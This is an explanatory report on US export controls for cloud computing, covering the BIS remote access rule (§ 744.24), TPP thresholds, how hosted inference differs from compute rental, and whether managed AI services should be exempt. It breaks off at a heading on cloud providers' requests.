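# Exempting managed AI services from export controls on cloud computing

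## What managed AI services are and how export controls work

A managed AI service is a cloud service in which the provider runs the hardware and the AI software, and the customer uses the service only through an interface. Examples include business chatbots and the programming interfaces that companies use to build AI into their own products. The most common kind is hosted inference, in which the provider runs a trained model in a data centre, and customers send it inputs and receive its outputs.

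The United States restricts who may obtain the advanced chips that run such models, and the restrictions affect China most. They are set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of commercial technology. For years they covered only the shipment of chips, so a Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could often rent time on one in another country. In November 2026 BIS added the remote access rule, which restricts the supply of chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Cloud providers want an exemption for managed AI services because the customers of those services never control the chips. An exemption is any provision that leaves a service outside a licence requirement, whether it is written as a definition, an exclusion or a licence exception.

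### The ladder of cloud services

Providers sell computing at several levels, which differ in how much they leave to the customer.

| Service | What the customer brings | What the customer controls | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare servers | All software, including the operating system | Every program on the machine | Building, power, network, repairs |
| Virtual machines with chips | An operating system and programs | Everything inside a share of a server, including the AI chips attached to it | The hardware and the software that divides it up |
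| Managed training | Training code and data | The model's design and the finished model | Allocation of machines, starting and restarting of jobs |
| Fine-tuning | Example data | The data and a few settings | The original model, the training program and usually the finished model |
| Private endpoint | A trained model | Which model runs and who may query it | Servers and serving software |
| Hosted inference | Inputs | The wording of requests and a few settings | The model, the serving software and the chips |

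Compute rental, also called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), gives the customer a bare server or virtual machine on which to run whatever it likes. The provider can see how heavily the chips are used and for how long, but ordinarily not what they are computing. In managed training, the provider runs the machines but the customer still controls the program, so the service is much closer to compute rental than its name suggests.

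Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a customer's data. A customer might upload a few thousand questions with the answers it wants, within whatever limits the provider sets on the amount of data. The provider's program then adjusts the model, and the customer queries the result through the same interface as before. A private endpoint is harder to classify because it looks like hosted inference from outside, but the customer chose the model and may have trained it elsewhere. A Chinese AI developer could use a private endpoint to serve its own model to its own users.

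Official terms do not follow these divisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on chip sales to China, requires the receiving facility to limit "Infrastructure as a Service (including AI model training and inference)". That phrase could cover nearly every row of the table. An exemption would work better if it described what the customer can do with a service instead of relying on the industry's name for it.

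### One request through a hosted model

Suppose an insurance company wants a summary of a claimant's letter. Its program sends the text to the provider over an encrypted connection, along with an account key, the name of a model and perhaps a maximum reply length. The provider's front-end server checks the key, records the usage, may screen the content, and passes the request to a group of chips that already hold a copy of the model.

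Software there splits the letter into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into numbers. The chips combine those numbers with the model's weights, the billions of numerical values set during training, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Then it converts the tokens back into words and returns them.

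The customer sends and receives text but never receives the model's weights. It cannot log in to the machine or load its own programs onto the chips, and it often does not know which country the chips are in. It usually shares the chips with other customers, because the provider processes many customers' requests together. Some services also give the model a small, isolated computing environment for running code it has written, normally on ordinary processors. The customer can still use the model's abilities, so if the model can write good software or plan an experiment, the customer gets the software or the plan.

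### Training and inference

Training produces the weights. A program feeds the model text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process over trillions of tokens. Inference uses the finished weights without changing them.

Training a model takes far more computation than generating a single reply. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and inference takes about two. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 5,000 of them would finish the training run in about 35 days. A reply of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or a fifth of a second on one chip at full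 speed. The training run takes as much computation as about 30 billion such replies, which a service with hundreds of millions of users could generate within months.

Although a single reply costs little, inference needs advanced chips, mostly because of the demands on memory. At 16 bits each, 100 billion weights fill 200 gigabytes, more than the 141 gigabytes on one H200, and the chips have to read the weights again for every new token. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so two chips sharing the model need about 21 milliseconds per token just to read the weights. Providers spread that time across many requests by answering them together with each pass through the weights. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, which reduces arithmetic and reading time, but the full set must still fit in memory. Less advanced chips can also run large models, but more slowly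 and at a higher cost per reply. In its rule on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security set limits on both processing power and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from memory.

The same chips are used for training and inference, and the two jobs overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, the model uses inference to write many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the program adjusts the model's weights towards the better ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is concerned with both jobs. Its remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, and lists weapons development and cyber-espionage among the dangers.

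### Items, exports and licences

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR apply to items, which are goods, software and technology (know-how such as designs and manuals). The items "subject to the EAR" are all those in the United States, those of US origin anywhere, and some foreign-made items that have enough American content or were made with American technology, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). An American chip therefore stays subject to the EAR after it reaches a data centre in Malaysia.

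The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export primarily as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, known as a deemed export. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. A person in Shanghai who runs a calculation on a chip in Virginia does not obviously do any of these things, because the chip has not moved or changed owners.

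A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends first on the item and its destination. BIS gives each controlled item a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It first imposed controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The most important destinations are those in Country Group D:5, which are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China (with Hong Kong), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Macau is not in the group, so BIS names it separately in its chip rules.

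An export can also need a licence because of who receives it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. The requirement therefore applies to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm.

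An end-use control depends on what someone will do with the item, and usually on what the exporter knows about that use. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the control by ignoring strong hints. The remote access rule is an end-use control on chips bound for certain data centres.

An exporter that needs a licence may still get one. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses applications by default, while under case-by-case review it weighs each one individually. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for US exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China, subject to conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The Chinese buyer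 must verify who its customers are, through know-your-customer checks, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran and several other places. BIS was therefore already asking about remote use in hardware licensing months before the remote access rule.

A licence exception lets an exporter that meets its terms ship without applying for a licence, usually in exchange for a limit and some reporting. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote License Exception LPP for small quantities of chips. It limited the computing power that one ultimate owner could receive each year from all suppliers together, and required that BIS be notified of shipments. The exception was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS never enforced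 and has since rescinded.

### Measuring computing power

Limits of this kind need a unit, and the EAR use total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes to entry 3A090 give the formula:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Qualcomm's *What does AI TOPS mean?* (2024) describes it as the operation that "executes the mathematical formulas at the core of AI workloads". The formula doubles MacTOPS because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS equals the TOPS (trillions of operations per second) on a data sheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length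 offsets this. When a chip can handle several lengths, the highest result counts. The formula excludes the doubled speed that data sheets often quote, which relies on skipping zeros.

The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It runs at half the speed on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. This is below the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review.

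The TPP of a shipment or a data centre is the sum of the TPP of all its chips, according to the instructions to licence applicants on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes the regulations. The remote access rule has a threshold of 12,000,000, which works out at 758 H200s. Because TPP measures only capacity, those chips have the same TPP whether they train a weapons model, summarise insurance letters or stand idle, so a TPP threshold cannot by itself separate one service from another.

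### Why remote use fitted badly

Long before the chip controls, companies asked BIS whether selling computing over the internet was a kind of export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied in an advisory opinion, a written answer to one company about the facts it presented. BIS concluded that providing computational capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If the customer exported the data a computation produced, the provider was not the exporter.

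BIS set limits on this. A provider that sent the customer controlled software or non-public instruction manuals was making an export. A US person also still needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. That restriction covers the person's actions, so it applies even when no item moves.

The opinion also discussed License Exception APP, which allowed exports of computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, "either physically or computationally". BIS had therefore restricted remote use before, through a condition on the sale of the machine. The company objected that a cloud moves work among many machines, so nobody could tell which user was on which one. BIS held that the condition did not apply where it was impossible to distinguish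 access to individual systems, because the condition assumed one identifiable machine. Providers of hosted inference pool their chips in much the same way, although today they can usually trace requests to an account.

In the opinion, BIS also gave a single answer for managed services and rental, though the distinction between them is the one that now matters most. The company had described customers "running pre-determined programs" on their own data, which sounds like a managed service, but had added that it could not see what application a customer was running, which sounds like rental.

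In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a company's question about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, since the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. The company had asked about encryption software, including its use by foreign governments, and BIS saw no basis for a licence requirement even in that case, as long as the software stayed on a server in the United States. Hosted inference works the same way, with a model in place of the encryption program. BIS did warn that an export of technology might still occur, and that warning applies more strongly to a model, which can explain how to do things, than to a program that scrambles files.

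These opinions are a weak basis for an industry to rely on. Latham & Watkins point out that they are specific to their facts, address providers' duties more than users', and were never meant as a comprehensive set of rules. Outside the agency, Villasenor (2011) had already listed the cloud's shared and scattered machines among the new difficulties for export control in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*. For a decade the gap had little to do with AI chips, because BIS did not yet have restrictions specific to them.

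After the controls of October 2022, a Chinese company could receive an advanced chip only if someone obtained a licence, but it could generally rent the same chip abroad without one. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described this gap and mentioned a press report that a Chinese firm had already used a cloud provider to get round the controls. The paper still recommended against cutting off cloud services to China as a whole, on the grounds that this would be infeasible and possibly harmful.

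The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) directly control a foreign person's use of an item over a network, with no shipment involved. Dave McCormick, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, said that BIS had no authority under existing law to require a licence for such access. BIS's remote access rule does not depend on the bill, because it attaches its licence requirement to the movement and use of the chips themselves. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipment. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judged that the rule materially narrows the earlier position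 on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

Renting a server to a customer is easy to compare to shipping them one, because the customer can do nearly everything an owner could except physically move it. It is less clear whether access to a hosted model should be treated like access to the chips it runs on. The model's user can do very little of what an owner of the chips could, but the chips still do computation for that user, and the answers may be worth more than the hardware time.

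## Working out whether a hosted service is already covered

An exemption matters only to a service that would otherwise need a licence. Since 19 November 2026, the main provision to check has been § 744.24 of the EAR, which the remote access rule added. Under it, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to or for certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case.

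The duty falls on the party that moves the chips or changes their use. This is often the provider of hosted inference, because large cloud companies ship chips to their own data centres abroad. Suppose an American provider runs a chat model on 20,000 H200s in Johor, Malaysia, and sells access to it across Asia. Before it ships more chips there, it has to consider what the chips are, where they are going, who owns its customers, what kind of access those customers get and how much, what it knows about these facts, and whether the rule's exclusion for one type of workload applies. For most of these questions, one clear answer is enough to take the service outside § 744.24.

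### The chips and their location

According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers everything in entries 3A090 and 4A090 except high-bandwidth memory. It also covers hardware that contains the same class of chip but falls under other entries, such as those for encryption, along with related software and technology. Entry 3A090 includes any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, so it covers the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832.

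Assembling the hardware abroad makes no difference. A foreign-made product normally falls outside the EAR if its share of controlled American content is below a threshold called the de minimis level. Section 744.24 has no such threshold, so an American chip still counts after a Taiwanese manufacturer builds it into a server. BIS also kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which brings many foreign-made chips under the EAR because they are made with American technology.

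The AI Diffusion Rule created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models, but the November rule removed it. A provider that copies its model to Johor therefore no longer faces a control-list entry aimed at weights, though the chips can still make a licence necessary under § 744.24.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses two phrases that seem to conflict. Its summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers", and its fuller description refers to data centres "wherever located". "Wherever located" is better read as "in any foreign country", because the licence requirement applies only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. None of these happens when an American company buys chips for delivery inside the United States, or imports them from Taiwan to Virginia, because an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. In its press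 release, BIS describes the rule's target as remote computing through "data centers in third countries", which fits this reading. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, instead takes the rule to cover a data centre anywhere.

If that is right, a service that runs wholly on chips in the United States is outside § 744.24, no matter how many Chinese customers it has. This follows from the definitions of the three transactions, but a provider with a lot of money at stake would want BIS to confirm it in writing. The result is also odd, because serving the same model to the same Beijing company could require a licence if the chips are in Johor but not if they are in Virginia.

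Johor raises a further problem because the November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these countries because chips sent there are at higher risk of being diverted elsewhere. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. BIS describes this exemption as applying only to the country requirement. An American provider shipping chips to Johor could therefore be exempt from that requirement and still need a licence because of its customers.

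### Who owns the customer

BIS had already applied the headquarters test to buyers of chips. The law firm Hogan Lovells traces the test to § 744.23, an end-user control from November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule moved it to § 742.6, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the test still applied, although the agency was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Section 744.24 extends the test to companies that use chips remotely.

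A German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary probably meets the test because it has its own headquarters in China, even though its ultimate parent is in Germany. A Shanghai sales office that is legally part of the German company probably does not. A student in Chengdu with a personal account seems to fall outside the test because the student has no headquarters or parent company.

Minority shareholdings are harder to assess. A Chinese fund that owns 20% of a Singapore start-up is not normally its parent, but the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to examine "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. A provider that examines all such ownership will collect more information than the test needs, and will then have to decide which shareholders count as parents.

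After the May guidance, Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, advised chip sellers to identify a buyer's parent company and headquarters before shipping. A chip seller may have a few hundred buyers, most of whom negotiate contracts, while the provider of a hosted model can have many thousands of business customers who signed up with an email address and a payment card. The provider may never have asked who owns them.

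### Whether a hosted model gives access to computing power

BIS's description of the control covers "direct or indirect access" to large amounts of computing power, supplied "to or for" an entity that meets the headquarters test. Renting chips to a Chinese company is direct access. Access is indirect if a Singapore reseller rents the chips and sublets them to a company in Hangzhou. The word "for" appears to also cover work done on a company's behalf. If a contractor in Jakarta trains a model that a Beijing client ordered and gives the client the weights, the data centre has supplied computing power for the client, even though the client never logged in.

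None of these words settles whether hosted inference counts. One argument for coverage is that the chips compute because the customer sent a request, and the customer usually pays by the length of the request and the reply. In ordinary English, the provider is computing for the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security also explains the rule as a way to prevent data-centre chips from being used at a level that permits "training or running" advanced models, and a hosted service runs such a model.

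The opposite reading rests on the word "access". A customer of hosted inference has access to a model, but can use the chips only to have its requests answered by a program that the provider chose. In its summary, BIS also describes the purpose more narrowly, as hindering companies in the listed countries from using American chips "to train advanced SI models", where SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI. Using a finished model, for example to summarise a letter, does not involve training one.

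Providers can also draw an argument from BIS's earlier drafting. When BIS opened the way for some chip sales to China in January 2026, it attached conditions about remote use. One, as printed in the Federal Register, concerned "unauthorized remote access" by prohibited parties. Another, according to the law firm Fenwick, barred giving prohibited users "remote access to an algorithm trained on the products". BIS had therefore already written about access to a model ten months before the remote access rule, yet the November description refers to computing power instead. Lawyers often treat a difference like this as deliberate.

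The inference is weaker than usual here because the two rules had different authors, and the later drafters may not have had the January wording in mind. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written. A provider that asks BIS what the phrase means may therefore get an answer that depends on officials outside BIS.

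The exclusion for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, also suggests that § 744.24 covers running a finished model (inference), at least when a Chinese company runs its own model on rented chips. Recommender systems spend much of their computing time on inference, so they would have had much less need of an exclusion if the section covered only training. A private endpoint, where the customer brings the model, is close to the case of a company running its own model on rented chips. The exclusion is weaker evidence about a provider that runs its own model and sells the answers.

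The older BIS opinions found that remote use of computing power or hosted software is not an export. Even if they remain fully valid, they also do not help the provider in Johor, because § 744.24 applies to the arrival or change of use of the chips. The provider may therefore need a licence for its hardware even if its answers are not exports.

Other managed services are easier to classify than hosted inference. Managed training is almost certainly covered, since the customer brings the program. Fine-tuning is less clear, but it fits "for an entity" better than answering a question does, because the chips adjust a model's weights on one customer's data and for that customer's use. The wording supports either answer for hosted inference, so a provider that sells to Chinese-owned companies from data centres abroad would be unwise to assume that it is outside the rule. It can ask BIS for an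 advisory opinion or keep the amount of computing below the threshold, where the question does not arise.

### How much computing power

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Exceeding that takes 758 H200s, as calculated earlier, or 758 of Nvidia's older H100s, which have less memory but the same peak arithmetic speed. (Some calculations give the H100 a TPP of 15,824 instead of 15,832 because they multiply the rounded 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second by 16.) Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the threshold.

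A cluster of 758 H200s is modest for training. It would take about 230 days to complete the training run described earlier, compared with about 35 days for 5,000 chips.

The same hardware can handle a large volume of inference. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published figures for one day of its own service in February 2025. On average it used about 1,814 H800s, which are H100s with slower connections between chips and the same TPP. The service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. At that rate, 758 chips would process about 254 billion input tokens a day and generate about 70 billion output tokens, enough for 70 million replies of 1,000 tokens each. DeepSeek also reported that an eight-chip server used only for generation produced about 14,800 tokens a second. That is 1,850 per chip, or 121 billion tokens a day for 758 chips, but a real service also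 needs chips to process the input. The model was large and used only some of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek could reuse stored results for more than half of the input. Other models and newer software will give different totals.

An ordinary business customer uses far fewer than 70 billion tokens a day. All the Chinese-owned customers of a popular service might together reach that number, and BIS's wording is inconsistent on whether to add up their use. The summary of the rule refers to data centres that supply "companies" in the listed countries, while the fuller description refers to computing power for "an entity". If the threshold applies to each customer separately, hosted inference will rarely reach it. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping the computing that serves customers from the listed countries separate from the rest, which seems to assume a single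 total for all those customers.

Somebody then has to decide how many of the shared chips a customer is using. With compute rental, they can count the chips, since the customer has particular machines for particular hours. A hosted model sends each request to whichever chips are free and processes it along with other people's. TPP measures capacity and contains no unit of time, so it doesn't determine how to count a customer who uses a fraction of every chip. For example, if Chinese-owned companies account for 3% of the computation in Johor over a month and 6% in the busiest hour, TPP doesn't determine which percentage to use.

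| Way of attributing shared chips | H200s attributed | Aggregate TPP | Above 12,000,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip that could answer these customers | 20,000 | 316.6 million | Yes |
| Share of computation in the busiest hour | 1,200 | 19.0 million | Yes |
| Share of computation over the month | 600 | 9.5 million | No |

Counting the whole pool fits the word "access" and is easy to check, but it would cover almost any large service with even one Chinese-owned customer. The monthly share is closest to what the customers consume, but it would let a customer use several thousand chips for a weekend and still have a low average for the month. This matters more for rental and fine-tuning than for chat. Counting the busiest hour limits such bursts but requires the provider to keep detailed records.

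The threshold applies across linked data centres as well as at a single one. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Hosted inference providers often work this way, moving requests between regions as demand changes, whereas a company that rents servers normally stays at one site. This part of the rule is therefore more likely to cover hosted services than compute rental. The firm's description has no geographical limit, so capacity in Virginia might count towards the total of a site in Johor that shares its traffic, even though chips delivered to Virginia need no licence.

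A provider can avoid most of this by giving Chinese-owned customers a separate pool of chips. If it sends all their requests to 757 H200s, and to no other chips in any linked facility, every method in the table gives a total of 11,984,824 TPP. At DeepSeek's rate, that pool would generate about 70 billion tokens a day. The drawbacks are that chips sit idle when those customers are asleep, replies slow down when they are busy, and the provider has to know which customers belong in the pool. Some providers may be able to serve all their Chinese-owned customers this way and not need an exemption.

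### What the supplier knows

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. An American cloud company shipping chips to its own data centre can hardly deny knowing whom that data centre serves. It is less clear what each company knows when one makes the servers, another owns the building and the chips, and a third rents the capacity to run its model. The server maker may know only that its customer runs a data centre in Malaysia. The owner knows that its tenant runs a model but may never see a list of the tenant's users, some of whom may be app developers with users of their own.

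The Bureau of Industry and Security expects each supplier in such a chain to make inquiries. If a data centre receives chips lawfully and later begins to provide significant computing power to companies in the listed countries, the bureau requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to obtain a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, it does not matter whether that person took part in the original sale. A hosted service can therefore come to need a licence without buying any chips, because its Chinese-owned customers send more requests. It would have to monitor the total computing power it provides to them continuously and, unless it had a licence by then, stop accepting their requests before the total reached the threshold.

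A provider that falls outside § 744.24 is still subject to the rest of the EAR. The law firm Baker McKenzie reminds data centre operators to keep checking earlier guidance when they take on clients or add capacity, and points to a BIS policy statement of 13 May 2025. Under that statement, which sets no minimum number of chips, a supplier may need a licence if it knows that somebody will use its chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of a party in China.

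### The exclusion for recommender systems

The requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). These systems typically pick a few hundred candidates from a catalogue of millions. A model then estimates how likely the user is to click on each item, buy it or watch it to the end, and the program displays the highest-scoring items first. The user's response is added to the training data, so training and inference both run throughout the day. BIS says it excludes these functions because they "do not pose the same national security threat".

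A Chinese-owned shopping or video app can therefore go on running its recommendations on large numbers of chips in third countries. The short description doesn't settle which other services qualify. Advertising systems work in much the same way, and "such as" suggests that the list of examples is open, but a general search engine or a shopping assistant built on a language model is more doubtful. Mixed use is another difficulty. If a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H200s and uses 1,500 for recommendations and 500 for a customer-service chatbot, the chips total 31.7 million TPP, far above the threshold, while the chatbot's share is 7.9 million. The retailer's supplier needs a licence only if the recommender chips are counted.

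The exclusion is a precedent for exempting managed AI services because it exempts a workload. A customer of the same nationality, using the same chips in the same quantity, could need a licence if the program had a different purpose. The exclusion also rests on a judgement about danger, not on who controls the chips, and the retailer in the example may have full control of its servers.

That makes the exclusion hard to enforce. Recent recommender systems use designs borrowed from language models and run on the same hardware, so a company that rents servers for recommendations can use them to train a language model the next day. A provider that rents out compute ordinarily cannot see which of the two a customer is doing, and must rely on the customer's word, the contract and indirect signs such as changes in how heavily the chips are used. A provider of hosted inference, by contrast, knows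 what program is running because it chose the program.

A general chat model has more potential for harm than a recommender, which produces only a list of products or videos. The chat model produces whatever its user can get it to write, including software, so its provider cannot rely on BIS's reason for excluding recommenders and has to supply its own. Managed services with a narrow function, such as transcribing speech or filtering spam, are closer to recommenders because their outputs are limited and the provider controls the program. They would have the strongest claim if BIS were to exclude a second workload.

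### Services already running

A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to these companies before the rule's publication has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that, a data centre that continues the service without a licence must, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". A data centre whose only large Chinese customer runs a recommender presumably doesn't need a licence, though Morrison Foerster says the interaction between the deadline and the exclusion needs analysis.

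The threat of future restrictions is an unusual sanction, since acting without a required licence normally brings a penalty for the act itself. BIS probably uses this threat because the chips in a continuing service stay where they are and do what they did before, so there is no new export or transfer to license. Its leverage comes from the operator's need for more chips, and is considerable when a hosted service replaces and adds hardware every year.

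This deadline is separate from the reprieve that BIS gave in May 2026 to data centres that might have received chips without a necessary licence. According to Hogan Lovells, those data centres could keep using, storing, disposing of and servicing the chips until further notice. Baker McKenzie notes that the reprieve protects "bona fide operators", a term that BIS did not define. The reprieve concerns how a data centre obtained its chips, and one that qualifies may still need a licence because of whom it serves.

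The rule took effect without prior public comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip that step. Comments are instead open for 60 days after publication. Because the sixtieth day, 18 January 2027, is a federal holiday, the deadline is 19 January. BIS accepts comments on regulations.gov under the number BIS-2026-0628. A provider that submits figures on Chinese traffic to support its case can keep them confidential if it marks them, explains the legal basis and also files a public version.

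Comments on an interim rule can still lead to changes, but these may not come soon. BIS issued its first chip controls as an interim final rule in October 2022 and revised them a year later through further interim rules (BIS, 2023). Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up sites. Providers of hosted inference also have reason to comment on the meaning of "to or for" and the treatment of shared chips. Since the comment period closes only a month before the licence deadline, providers of existing services should not expect an answer in time to decide whether to apply.

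### The Remote Access Security Act and BIS's authority

Senator McCormick argued for the Remote Access Security Act on the grounds that BIS had no authority over remote access. The administration issued a rule without waiting for the bill. That decision is partly compatible with his argument, because section 744.24 regulates chips on their way to a data centre, and the 2018 Act gives BIS authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS has also long made licences depend on what the buyer will do with an item. For a new shipment to Johor, BIS's description of the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls" is hard to fault.

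The case is weaker for chips that are already abroad. A change of use within one country can count as an in-country transfer, and § 744.24 treats the start of large-scale service to Chinese companies as such a change. An operator could object that no one new has received the chips, since their owner and location are the same and BIS told the industry in 2009 that a remote user of computing power does not receive the machine.

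The objection has more force for hosted inference than for rental. A new rental customer loads its own software, so the chips immediately start doing visibly different work. When a Beijing company opens an account with a hosted model, the chips run the same program as before, and only the source of some requests is new. BIS could answer that end use has always included whom the work is for. It could also point to License Exception APP, whose conditions once covered remote use. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's assertions about earlier data centre deployments as significant but contestable.

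A court may never decide the point. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. That exemption allowed the department to skip advance comment, and it also removes the usual way for companies to challenge federal regulations in court. A challenger would have to argue that BIS acted entirely outside its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, which is a much harder case to win. Large cloud companies also depend on BIS for licences and have little wish to sue it.

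The bill would remove most of the doubt by adding remote access to the activities that BIS may control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person accessing an item through a network connection, such as a cloud service, from a different location. BIS could then require the cloud provider to get a licence for the access itself. It would no longer matter whether the chips had moved or been put to a new use, so services that were running before November 2026 would need no special deadline. BIS could also control remote access to data centres in the United States, which would be the largest change for American providers that serve Chinese customers from Virginia.

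Passing the bill would not settle whether hosted inference is covered. Someone who sends a question to a model makes a remote chip do work, but it is unclear whether that counts as access to the chip, and § 744.24 raises the same problem. The bill also lets BIS decide when to require licences, so the scope of any exemption for managed services would depend on later regulations unless the Senate wrote an exemption into the bill.

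The bill is still before the Senate, and it lapses if it has not passed both chambers when the present Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. A sponsor would then have to introduce it again, and it would go back through committee and both chambers. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended, and its supporters started again in 2025. The quickest way left is to attach the text to a larger bill that Congress has to pass, which is how the Export Control Reform Act became law as part of the annual defence bill in 2018. If the bill lapses, § 744.24 stays in force on its existing legal basis, and services that run on chips in the United States remain outside it.

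## What cloud providers have asked for

Cloud companies argued against broad limits on remote access almost three years before § 744.24 took effect. Most of their public requests respond to earlier proposals, and only a few concern managed services. The most precise wording for an exclusion comes from a 2024 proposal on identifying customers, which would not have required any licences.

### The October 2023 request for views

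When BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023, it also asked whether and how to stop Chinese companies from using controlled chips through the cloud. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* summarises more than 100 pages of replies.

Microsoft opposed a rule covering all Chinese customers and wanted BIS to restrict specific organisations instead, including those on the Entity List (foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US items), the Military End User List and the Unverified List (companies whose reliability BIS could not confirm). It also suggested that the Commerce Department require cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks instead of imposing export controls. The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, also preferred restrictions on specific entities if BIS acted at all. The council and BSA,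 an association of software companies, objected that cloud controls would contradict the advisory opinions BIS had given in 2009 and 2011.

These requests distinguished between customers rather than services. Under Microsoft's approach, a Chinese company that was not on any list could have rented a thousand chips as freely as it could query a chatbot.

Researchers disagreed about whether to act. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wanted limited controls soon, aimed at military and intelligence users and extremely large training runs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought too few Chinese entities were seeking remote access to justify the cost.

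BIS did not impose a licence requirement for cloud access at that point. In January 2024 Commerce proposed customer checks, the approach Microsoft preferred, although the proposal originated in two executive orders rather than Microsoft's comment.

### BSA's exclusion for platforms and software

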